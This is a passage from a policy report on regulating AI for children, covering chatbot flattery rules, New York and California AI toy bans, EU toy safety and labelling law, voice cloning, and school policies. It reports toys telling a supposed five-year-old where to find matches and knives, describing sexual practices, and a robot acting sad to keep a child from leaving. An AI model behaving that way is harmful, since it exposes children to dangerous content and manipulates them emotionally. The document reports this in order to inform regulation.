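Regulators could use the comparison with people as a test. They could write a set of quarrels that children might describe, collect answers from parents and teachers, and measure how much more often a chatbot takes the child's side than the adults do. They would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The test would measure only a chatbot's overall tendency, so it couldn't show whether a particular reply was excessive.

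This research also shows a gap in SB 1119. Suppose a girl says she has stopped speaking to her best friend over a minor slight, and the chatbot replies, "That makes sense. You don't owe her an explanation." The reply contains no praise and arguably no flattery, but it is the kind of endorsement that Cheng and colleagues measured. New York's ban on "sycophancy" fits this reply better, though New York doesn't define the term either.

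### What young users could lose

Some young people report benefits from companion chatbots. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The participants were adults who had chosen to use Replika, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish how many would have recovered without Replika. Even so, 30 such reports are a reason to be careful about removing emotional support from chatbots.

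There is less evidence on minors. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 39% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised skills with them, such as starting a conversation, and then used those skills in real life. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis mentions better social skills and less loneliness as possible benefits, but cites no study for them.

The type of use also seems to matter. In a survey of chatbot users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so the survey can't show that the chatbot made them unhappy. Still, the difference gives regulators a reason to treat using a chatbot for practice and learning differently from using one as a substitute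 friend.

New York's law makes that distinction poorly. Read literally, it prohibits a chatbot from playing a classmate to help a shy 14-year-old practise asking to join a study group, because the chatbot would be presenting itself as a human character. The same reading prohibits a history exercise in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln.

New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy mentions self-harm on Monday, the law appears to stop the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, and it has no explicit exception for safety. SB 1119 also restricts memory, but it exempts information needed to keep a child safe, as well as a child's preferences, including in educational settings. New York's attorney general could perhaps soften the effect through regulations, but an exception in the statute would have been more secure.

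### The objection that the rules are vague

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council, an employers' group, objected more strongly to an earlier version of the bill in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026). It argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational and general-purpose ones.

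One reply is that precise rules are easy to evade. If a statute bans the words "I'll miss you", a company can have its chatbot say, "It'll be so quiet here without you." Legislators often use general standards for this reason. American consumer law, for example, bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. New York's attorney general can also write regulations that explain the terms.

This reply works better for some features than for others. A tester can have a chatbot respond to 1,000 goodbyes and count how often it claims to feel something, and most people would agree on the count. They would agree much less on what counts as "flattery" or "emotional appeals". A company that can't tell what those terms prohibit may remove harmless encouragement, such as praise for a child who has understood fractions, or block minors altogether.

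New York's law also takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it, which leaves little time to settle such questions. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing examples of acceptable and prohibited replies, including an acceptable way for a chatbot to say goodbye.

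## AI toys: sales bans and product-safety law

Rules on flattery and goodbyes try to improve how a chatbot talks while leaving it on sale. New York and California have instead decided to stop sales of AI toys for several years. The European Union will let companies keep selling them, but from 2030 companies will have to assess a toy's risks to children's mental health before selling it. Which approach makes more sense depends largely on whether anyone can test an AI toy well enough to call it safe.

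### New York's five-year ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's toy law on 24 November 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans manufacturing, distributing, selling, exchanging or holding for sale a "chatbot toy" in the state. Parents can keep a toy they already own.

A chatbot toy is a children's toy with an AI companion embedded in or integrated with it. The law uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which is a product its maker designs or intends for play by children aged 12 or younger. That definition also considers packaging and advertising, so the maker's age label alone doesn't determine whether a product is a children's toy. This should help with the Amazon listings Daily Voice describes, where many sellers advertised a toy as suitable from age 3 but listed it under ages 16 to 18.

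The definition of "AI companion" comes from an earlier New York law and is narrower than "chatbot". To qualify, a system must simulate a lasting, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) quotes at length the governor's announcement, which describes a ban on toys with AI chatbots in general. But a maker might escape the ban by removing a toy's memory, even though the toy could still explain how to light a match.

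The ban starts on 22 February 2027, the 90th day after signing, so shops can sell the toys throughout this holiday season. The attorney general can then ask a court to stop a violation and can seek up to $15,000 per day for each one, without proving that the toy hurt anybody. However, the enforcement clause mentions only "operators", meaning businesses that operate or provide the AI companion in a toy. The company that provides the AI clearly qualifies, but a department store could argue that it only sells the toy.

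### California's four-year pause

California's SB 867 became law on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot, and possessing one with intent to sell it. The law defines a toy as a physical product that a company designs, markets or manufactures for children under 16 to play with. The bill originally covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots*, and a later version raised the limit to under 18. The final law, unlike New York's, covers a robot marketed to 14-year-olds.

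The text gives no start date, but new California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, and toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) also gives that date.

The exemptions come from California's general definition of a companion chatbot. The one most relevant to toys covers standalone voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. A toy that plays songs and reports the weather might be exempt, but one that tells a child it missed them would not be.

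| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children aged 12 and under | For children under 16 |
| Start | 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| End | February 2032 | 1 January 2031 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | People injured by a violation |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 per day per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

The private remedies described in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill may deter toy makers less than New York's penalties do, because a parent whose child heard something disturbing may struggle to show a legal injury.

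### What testers heard

Both states relied on tests by PIRG, the consumer group that examined seven toys this year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round in detail. That round began with four toys, but one couldn't hold an internet connection, which left a teddy bear called Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) and the Miko 3 robot.

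Adult researchers talked to the toys and set the user's age to 5 on the two that had an age setting. They asked where to find knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion. They repeated some of these questions in conversations lasting 10 minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on.

In short exchanges, the toys mostly changed the subject or suggested asking an adult, but Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old to look for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Kumma did much worse in long conversations. After a researcher mentioned "kink", it explained several sexual practices and asked which would be most fun to explore. It later brought up role play between teachers and students without prompting. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions.

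The researchers also told each toy that they had to go. Kumma said that was fine and that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. The rocket sometimes said goodbye cheerfully and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 once displayed a scared expression and shook from side to side. Asked how it would feel if the user left, it replied, "I would feel very sad". When a researcher said they wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG couldn't tell whether the toy's maker had intended this.

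The makers responded differently. FoloToy, which makes Kumma, suspended sales in 2025, and in PIRG's 2026 test the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. Alilo, which makes a plastic bunny for children as young as 3, promised a rigorous review after its own failure in 2025. A year later the bunny again gave sexual advice, and it told researchers where to find bleach and knives. Companies can fix the worst replies fairly quickly, as FoloToy did, but bad publicity doesn't always make them do so.

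Common Sense Media separately tested three toys, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13 (CapRadio, 2026). More than a quarter of the replies were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). Like PIRG's results, this figure depends heavily on what the testers asked.

### Studies of children at play

Few studies have looked at children playing with these toys. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported on 14 young children who had played with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot. When one child told Gabbo "I love you", it answered with a stiff reminder to follow its guidelines. When another said "I'm sad", it replied that it was a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun. It also handled pretend play badly. Fourteen children are too few to estimate how common such responses are, but the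 examples suggest that a toy can avoid every forbidden topic and still respond poorly to a child.

Older research shows that children readily believe robots have feelings. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. An experimenter then shut the robot in a closet while it protested. Most children thought the robot had feelings and could be a friend, and just over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. Most children who own talking bears are younger than those in the study, and they are probably at least as inclined to see a toy this way.

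Some evidence also points to benefits. In a study published in 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues read stories to 117 children aged 3 to 6. For some of the children, a conversational program asked questions during the story. They understood it better than children who only listened, and about as well as those who discussed it with a person. The researchers had written the program's questions in advance, so the result supports a carefully designed reading partner more than a toy that will talk about any subject.

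None of these studies followed children long enough to show whether a talking toy changes how they make friends, so that concern is still theoretical. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told CapRadio that magical thinking is normal and healthy when children aged 5 and under play with ordinary toys. An AI toy differs because it answers as if it had feelings. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy, and that AI toys often reverse the balance. This is plausible, but better models won't necessarily ease the concern. A more capable toy would have responded to "I'm sad" better than Gabbo did, and that might have made a child more attached to it.

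### What toy-safety law checks

American law already requires proof of safety before a toy goes on sale, but the proof concerns the toy's physical design and materials. An outside laboratory must test products for children aged 12 or younger. Murray and colleagues count more than 100 tests and standards for toys, covering hazards such as sharp edges, small parts and easily opened battery compartments. Lead may not exceed 100 parts per million, and each of eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, may not exceed 0.1%.

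These tests work because a laboratory can measure lead in one bear and expect much the same result from the next one off the production line. But a chatbot's answers vary, and its developer can replace the model after the test. Kumma could have passed every physical and chemical test in the same year that it was explaining sexual role play. The Toy Association, which represents about 850 toy makers, points out that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards, but none of those standards limits what a toy may say.

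The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation goes further by expressly extending toy safety to children's mental health, wellbeing and cognitive development. It took effect in January 2026, but companies have until 1 August 2030 to comply. Before selling a toy, the maker must assess its hazards, including any risk that a connected toy poses to mental health. Each toy will also carry a digital product passport, a record of its compliance that customs officers and buyers can open by scanning a code.

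The maker usually carries out this assessment itself if it follows official European standards that cover all of the toy's hazards. Otherwise an outside body must examine the toy. No such standard yet covers a chatbot's effect on a child's mental health, so a toy with a chatbot may well need an outside examination, which could make it high-risk under the AI Act. But the AI Act's duties for toys start in August 2028, two years before the new toy rules. Until the new rules apply, toys fall under the 2009 toy directive, which doesn't specifically mention mental health.

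The regulation also doesn't specify how to measure a risk to a child's cognitive development. A maker can count dangerous replies in 10,000 test conversations, but no laboratory has an equivalent procedure for measuring the effects of a child's year-long attachment to a toy. Until one exists, the mental-health part of the assessment may consist of a few pages of the maker's own reasoning.

### What anyone would learn in five years

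The sponsors of the American bans say a pause will allow time to solve this problem. Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator behind that state's ban, said it would let the state study the toys' effects on children and create protections. Senator Steve Padilla, California's sponsor, says in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the pause will give lawmakers time to update toy law. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, says children should not be experimental subjects for new products.

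Neither law requires anyone to study the toys. The text of New York's toy law doesn't create a task force to study their developmental impact, although MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* refers to one. The law also provides no money for research and sets no deadline for a report or a safety standard. Both bans expire automatically. Unless New York's legislature acts again, companies can resume selling the toys there in February 2032 under the same rules as today.

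Some of the missing evidence could be gathered in less than five years. A state laboratory could choose a set of children's questions, put them to every toy on the market and publish failure rates within months. Studying effects on attachment would take longer. To detect a small effect, about a fifth of the usual spread between children, a randomised trial needs roughly 400 children with the toy and 400 without it. That is many times the size of the Cambridge study, but a well-funded team could run the trial for a year and report before 2032.

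The long-term effects of AI toys won't be clear when New York's five-year ban ends, since a child who is 3 when it begins will be only 8. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, says the full effects may not be known until the first generation raised with AI companions grows up. If she is right, that supports a permanent ban or a cautious standard better than it supports a five-year pause.

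New York's law might hinder research on chatbot toys. It bans distributing the toys as well as selling them and has no exception for studies, so a university that gave 400 toys to families could be breaking the law. California's text doesn't mention distribution, so researchers there may be freer to give toys to families.

A temporary ban can still be sensible if nobody learns much during it, because children lose little by playing with an ordinary teddy bear instead. That is a good argument for caution with three-year-olds, but it applies as much in the ban's fifth year as in its first, so legislators who rely on it should say what would persuade them to allow the toys again. New York could still fund a trial and require a draft standard by, say, 2030, so that the legislature has something to vote on before the ban expires.

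### Objections to the bans

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes the main case against California's law. The libertarian think tank argues that the ban is too broad, denies children potentially useful technology and discourages companies from investing and working together. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California also opposed the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

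The criticism that the ban is too broad has some merit. The ban treats FoloToy's repaired Kumma bear and the Alilo bunny alike, so FoloToy gains nothing in California from the repair. A licence for toys that pass independent tests would give makers a reason to improve. However, such a licence could cover dangerous and sexual replies fairly soon, but not children's attachment to the toys, which many supporters of the bans consider the bigger problem. Common Sense Media (2026) found that only 22% of parents want an AI toy to serve as a companion, and 56% explicitly don't.

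The loss to education from the bans is probably modest. Murray and colleagues accept that chatbots can help children learn, and cite a study in which one improved results in primary-school English classes for foreign learners. But they say researchers see more promise in specialised systems than in the general-purpose chatbots inside today's toys. The bans also cover only toys, so a child can still use a reading tutor on a tablet. The hardest cases are playful devices for children who need extra help, such as a robot that helps an autistic child practise conversation, because neither law exempts them.

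Online shopping is a bigger practical problem. In 2025 FoloToy shipped Kumma from China through its own website, and New York's attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a small foreign seller. About 4 million small parcels were arriving in the United States each day that year, far too many for customs officers to open. Neither ban prevents a family from putting an ordinary bear next to a phone running a chatbot, either.

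The usual reply is that most families buy from a few large marketplaces, which are much easier to reach. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon recently removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, and now requires brands to get approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements before selling AI toys. These steps may do more than either state law to keep the toys out of homes this winter, since neither ban has started and Amazon's removals weren't limited to two states. However, eBay had not done the same by early December, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

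Amazon's rule is a form of proof before sale in which a private company is the judge. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants the approval process to be transparent and to involve experts on child development. It also found that a few AI toys had got past the rule and that AI companions marketed to adults were still on sale. A maker might therefore try to get a cuddly robot back onto the site by advertising it to adults.

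## Synthetic voices and AI-generated media for children

A story app can copy a father's voice from a half-minute recording and use it to read his four-year-old a new bedtime story. The toy bans and chatbot laws don't cover such an app, but other rules deal with labels, consent to copying a voice, and the platforms that distribute AI-made videos. Many of those rules are written for an audience that can read and understand a notice.

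### How software makes and copies a voice

Text-to-speech software turns writing into sound in several steps. The system in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) works like this:

1. One model reads the text and predicts a string of speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of speech. This resembles the way a chatbot predicts words.
2. A second model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment.
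3. A program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

To clone a voice, the software also needs a reference recording of the person. It can place the recording and its transcript before the new text, so that the model continues in the same voice. Or it can use the recording without a transcript, for example by converting the voice into a set of numbers that guide the model's output. Neither method requires retraining the model for each new speaker.

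*Update COPPA 2.0 to Strengthen Children's Online Voice Privacy* (Dutta, 2024) put the speech needed for a good voice clone at 15 seconds. Some systems now need less. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated clones' resemblance to the real speakers at an average of 4.03 out of 5 when the software had 8 seconds of speech, and 3.87 when it had 2.

A clean recording also matters. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, accepts 3 to 30 seconds of speech but recommends at least 20. In tests using recordings with loud background noise, the cloned voice skipped 29% to 49% of the words. A family video with the television on might therefore produce a poor clone, but a clear voice message could be enough.

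*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that anyone can download and run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. People can therefore clone a voice at home without sending the recording to a company that might refuse. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) extends cloning to a video generator, so a character in a generated film could speak in a parent's voice.

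Adults have trouble recognising voice clones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time and identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026) describes a Fraunhofer study in which 1,768 listeners identified AI voices 71% of the time, but also mistook more than a third of real voices for fakes. There is less evidence on children. For Child-Centered AI Lab's *Did a Human Say That, or Did AI?*, Harvard researchers are recruiting 6- to 10-year-olds to study how they tell human and AI voices apart.

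### Five uses that raise different questions

When an AI narrator's voice is invented rather than copied from a real person, the main questions are whether the story is good and whether the child learns from it. Virginia Tech's *Reimagining Early Learning Through AI-Enhanced Parent-Child Playful Joint Reading* describes TaleMate, which lets parents and children choose AI voices for the characters in a book they read together. Children may also wonder who wrote the story. One child asked "Did a robot write that?" in Ratner and colleagues' study of AI-generated stories.

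A synthetic voice is more personal when it is cloned from a parent's. StoryBee's *Daddy, can you read me a story tonight?* advertises an app that reads in a parent's copied voice, and Stealth Optional's *AI speaker clones parents’ voices to read bedtime stories in their stead* describes a speaker from the toy maker Takara Tomy that does the same. Cloning could particularly help parents who struggle to read. Respeecher's *The Impossible Bedtime Story* says the company's partnership with the literacy group ProLiteracy served these parents. But a young child may think the parent is really speaking, even when the software says something the parent never approved.

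A licensed AI copy of a character or celebrity can still produce unsuitable content. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the game Fortnite, using the late actor James Earl Jones's voice with his family's approval, and players soon got it to swear. Favourite characters can also be very effective in selling products to children, which is why American television rules have long barred a programme's characters from advertising to children during that programme.

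An adult can use real-time voice software to sound like a child in a game's voice chat. The danger is grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. A duty to label synthetic voices won't prevent this, because a speaker who intends to deceive won't comply.

Video generators let one person produce very large numbers of songs and cartoons for toddlers. These videos can be repetitive, frightening or wrong about how to cross a road, even if they copy nobody and contain nothing obscene. This raises the question of who should check them before small children see them.

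### How children respond to synthetic voices

Young children often believe that a talking machine has a mind. *The minds of machines* (2023) asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. According to Duke University, children tended to think that Alexa, but not the Roomba, could think and get upset. These beliefs weakened with age. Flanagan, one of the researchers, attributes the difference between the two devices to Alexa's ability to talk. They differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a product doesn't need a face or a body to seem alive.

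People may still sense a person behind a voice they know is artificial. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when they knew the speech came from a machine. That research wasn't specific to children.

Young children also trust voice assistants as sources of facts. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 310 American children aged 4 to 6. Children chose between a voice assistant and another child in the first experiment, and between an assistant and a teacher in the second. In both, they preferred to ask the assistant their science questions and were more likely to accept its answers. They rated the assistant as good at explaining even when it gave circular answers, such as saying that the lights turn on because somebody turned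 on the switch.

These experiments provide little evidence about how a synthetic voice sounds, because an experimenter read all the answers aloud. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because it was the one each child knew best, while the teacher was just a picture.

In *The Epistemic Trust of 3- to 6-Year-Olds in Digital Voice Assistants* (2023), a Chinese study, children stopped trusting an inaccurate assistant, though 3-year-olds were less sensitive to its errors.

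It isn't clear whether children's trust in assistants rises or falls between ages 4 and 6. The Chinese study found that 6-year-olds trusted assistants more than 4- and 5-year-olds did, but the American 6-year-olds were more likely than the 4-year-olds to choose the teacher.

In *Children's preferences for virtual agents with natural and synthetic voices*, Veneziano, Sarno and colleagues (2026) presented 132 children aged 4 to 10 with eight virtual characters, half with human voices and half with synthetic ones. The younger children showed no clear preference. The older children preferred natural voices and found natural adult voices clearer and more trustworthy. A slightly robotic voice might therefore make a nine-year-old wary but have little effect on a four-year-old.

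Children can learn from stories that no adult reads to them. *Can the computer replace the adult for storybook reading?* (Takacs, Swart and Bus, 2014) combined 29 studies covering 1,272 children and found no significant difference in learning between multimedia stories and printed stories shared with an adult. The multimedia stories had features such as animation and sound effects, so this result doesn't show that a synthetic voice alone is as good as a parent.

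In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a 2017 study of 45 preschoolers, a robot told a story in either a lively or a flat voice. Children who heard the lively voice paid closer attention and told longer versions of the story four to six weeks later. A rule requiring all synthetic voices to sound robotic might therefore make them less effective for teaching.

None of these experiments used a clone of the child's own parent's voice. According to research cited in *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, children under five prefer to learn from familiar people over knowledgeable strangers, and familiar voices help them learn. If that also holds for cloned voices, a clone of a father's voice could work well for storytelling, but his child might be slow to question anything it said.

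### Labels and hidden marks in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two main duties for synthetic media. Providers of AI systems must mark the audio, images, video and text they generate in a form that software can detect. Deployers, meaning those who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered audio, images or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

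Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and further marking duties followed on 2 December, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In June, the European Commission released a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for meeting the duties (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a group of national representatives, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. The code's hidden marks combine digitally signed information attached to a file with a watermark that people can't perceive (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)).

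The duties affect the five uses differently. A father who clones his voice at home isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Evidently artistic or satirical works only have to disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

| Use | Must the provider add a hidden mark? | Must anyone tell the child? |
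|---|---|---|
| Invented narrator | Yes | Probably not, if the voice resembles no real person |
| Cloned parent, made at home | Yes | No |
| Celebrity's cloned voice in a published story | Yes | Probably, perhaps in the lighter form for artistic works |
| Adult disguised as a child | Yes, but the speaker may use software without marks | A duty would have little effect on someone who intends to deceive |
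| AI-made cartoon | Yes | Probably not, if nobody would mistake it for real footage |

Even where the law requires a label, it may not help a four-year-old. The code's icon is built around the letters "AI". Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that labels with clear text worked better in user tests than icons alone. This supports adding text for adults, but it won't help a child who can't read.

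For audio, the code requires a spoken disclaimer in plain language, with reminders in longer recordings (eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*). "This audio was generated by artificial intelligence" will mean little to a four-year-old. "A computer is pretending to be Daddy" is better, though no experiment has shown that children of this age would remember it by the middle of a story.

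Hidden marks may help young children more than labels do. A tablet's children's mode could read the marks and block AI-made videos, or let parents choose which ones to allow. But Article 50 doesn't require the tablet maker or the video platform to look for the marks. Re-recording a sound through a microphone may damage its watermark, and someone running an open model on their own computer can often remove the step that adds one.

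### Who may copy a voice

Consent laws protect the person whose voice someone copies. California already bans companies from using a person's voice in products or advertising without consent. Tobey and colleagues report that SB 1111, which the legislature passed in 2026, would clarify that two state impersonation laws also cover digital replicas of real people. SB 1050 would require a clear notice in advertisements that prominently feature an invented AI performer. It would cover audio-only advertisements, which New York's similar law does not. In mid-September both bills were awaiting the governor's decision.

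These laws do little for young listeners. If an actor agrees to let a company clone his voice for a cartoon bear, the consent laws are satisfied regardless of what the bear says. SB 1050's notice would reach children only if the advertiser made it audible and easy to understand, and even then most young children wouldn't understand why it mattered.

A child generally holds the rights to her own voice, but a parent exercises them for her. In California, a company needs consent from a minor's parent or guardian to use the child's voice commercially. Privacy law also applies, since recordings and voiceprints count as personal data. A family can therefore decide whether a company may copy a child's voice.

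A child may grow up and disagree with a parent's decision to license their voice. In 1983 New York's highest court held that the actress Brooke Shields couldn't withdraw her mother's consent to nude photographs taken when she was 10. A voice licence could cause a similar problem, because a company might keep generating new speech from recordings made years earlier. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would limit licences for a minor's digital replica to five years and end them when the person turns 18. That seems a sensible minimum, because a parent can't know how a clone will be used ten years later.

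Company policies on cloning children's voices aren't always clear. StoryBee tells parents they can't clone a child's voice, but its *How AI Storytelling Helps Kids Fall in Love With Reading* invites them to do so.

Voice models usually train on audio features, which are measurements that software extracts from a recording. Dutta warns that a company could delete a child's recording but keep the features, and proposes that federal law require companies to delete both. The proposal would also treat an avatar generated from a child's image, audio or video as personal information.

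Criminal law has moved fastest on sexual deepfakes of children and adults, and these laws don't depend on a child reading or understanding anything. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalises publishing non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes, with heavier penalties when they show a minor. The first conviction under the act came in April 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Is it all becoming clear?*, Britain has introduced a law against creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the package that added the EU's new ban on AI tools for making such images (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

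### AI-made videos for small children

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI videos that show real people doing things they never did or events that never happened. If they don't, YouTube can add a label itself or remove the video (Chen, 2026, *YouTube Mandates AI Video Labels But Promotes AI Music*). The rule exempts plainly unrealistic material such as animation, so it misses most AI cartoons for toddlers, and a four-year-old couldn't read the label on the videos it does cover.

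YouTube's payment rules may matter more. In July 2026 it tightened them to stop "inauthentic content" from earning advertising money, but it did not ban AI videos (Pal, 2026, *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*). Channels cannot earn this money if they upload large amounts of repetitive, low-quality or emotionally manipulative video, or if they use AI characters to discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, 2026, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*). Children benefit if the rules lead fewer people to make such videos.

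Dömös (2026) reports in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* that Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that posted only AI-made videos. Together, these channels had more than 63 billion views and might earn about $117 million a year. The figures cover viewers of all ages, so they don't show how much small children watch these videos.

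YouTube has also shut down 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and begun testing surveys in which viewers can flag low-quality AI videos. Some people who make videos without showing their faces say the crackdown penalises them too (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Surveys seem poorly suited to toddlers, who can't fill them in and may happily watch a bad video repeatedly.

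A duty on the distributor would suit children better. Since its 2019 settlement with the FTC over children's privacy, YouTube has required creators to state whether a video is made for children. YouTube could check those videos for AI marks and have a person review a channel before recommending it to young children.

A 2025 California law requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard marks and show users where content came from, but it doesn't require them to treat AI-made videos differently for children. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to protect minors' safety, but it has no specific rule for AI-made cartoons.

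Human review would be expensive, and platforms would probably offer fewer children's videos as a result. That tradeoff seems acceptable for under-fives, who don't need millions of videos. Platforms should also judge a video's quality and not just its origin, because a careful teacher may use AI to animate a good lesson, and people made plenty of bad children's videos before generative AI.

### Disguised voices in live chat

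The main proposals for voice chat come from Ben Colman. While his children were playing Roblox, he heard what he believed were adults using AI to sound like children. In the World Economic Forum's *Real-time deepfakes are rewriting the rules of child safety*, he argues that platforms should analyse live voices for signs of AI and that lawmakers should extend deepfake laws to real-time impersonation. Colman runs Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company (Biometric Update, *Synthetic voice attacks challenge trust across platforms and systems*), so he has a commercial interest in these proposals.

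His account shows how the deception could work, but not how common it is, and he didn't confirm who was speaking. The article also says the US clearing house for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 a year earlier. Those reports cover many kinds of abuse, and there is no separate count for disguised voices.

Colman is right that checking a user's age at sign-up leaves a gap. An adult could be correctly identified as an adult and still use a child's voice, or get past the check and join a group meant for children. Detection in live chat wouldn't require a four-year-old to notice or report anything.

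If 10 million people use voice chat in a day and a detector for altered voices wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 genuine voices, it will flag 10,000 of them, some of them children's. Some players also have innocent reasons to change their voices, such as protecting their privacy, playing a character or using a speech aid. Platforms should therefore at least have a person review a case before banning anyone. They would also have to process large amounts of children's speech to find the few dangerous users, so they should at least delete the audio immediately.

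A simpler safeguard for young children is to turn voice chat off unless a parent has approved the other person. This doesn't depend on recognising a fake voice, and it also protects children from adults who use their own voices. It would be too strict for most teenagers, who often play with people they have met online.

### Limits on how a voice is designed

Regulators could also restrict what companies do with a synthetic voice, as some laws already restrict chatbots' claims to have feelings. A story app could be allowed to use a parent's cloned voice only to read text the parent has approved, and never to answer the child's questions or ask her to buy something. The child might still believe her father was reading, but the voice would say only what he had agreed to. A company can build this restriction into the app, and a tester can easily check it.

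Making the voice sound artificial is a weaker option. Veneziano and colleagues' results suggest that young children may not care about the difference, and a flat delivery could make stories less engaging. A short recording of the real parent before each story, explaining that a computer will read it, would keep the expressive voice and use a speaker the child already trusts. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking children afterwards who read the story and whether that person was in the room.

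## Schools and teachers: permitting, buying and teaching AI

A school can forbid or allow AI in lessons and on its own devices, set conditions when it buys software, and teach children how AI behaves. It can't change how a chatbot works or stop a shop from selling a talking toy. In the United States, school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, make most of these decisions. Some states now require districts to adopt AI policies. Ohio gave every district until 1 July 2026 to do so, according to News From The States, and a new Idaho law requires local policies and bars AI from replacing human teachers.

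### The decisions in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 the country's two largest school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a one-year ban covering its classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when students are about 13. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human connection, and should work through hard problems themselves (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026)). The city also bars companion chatbots in every grade.

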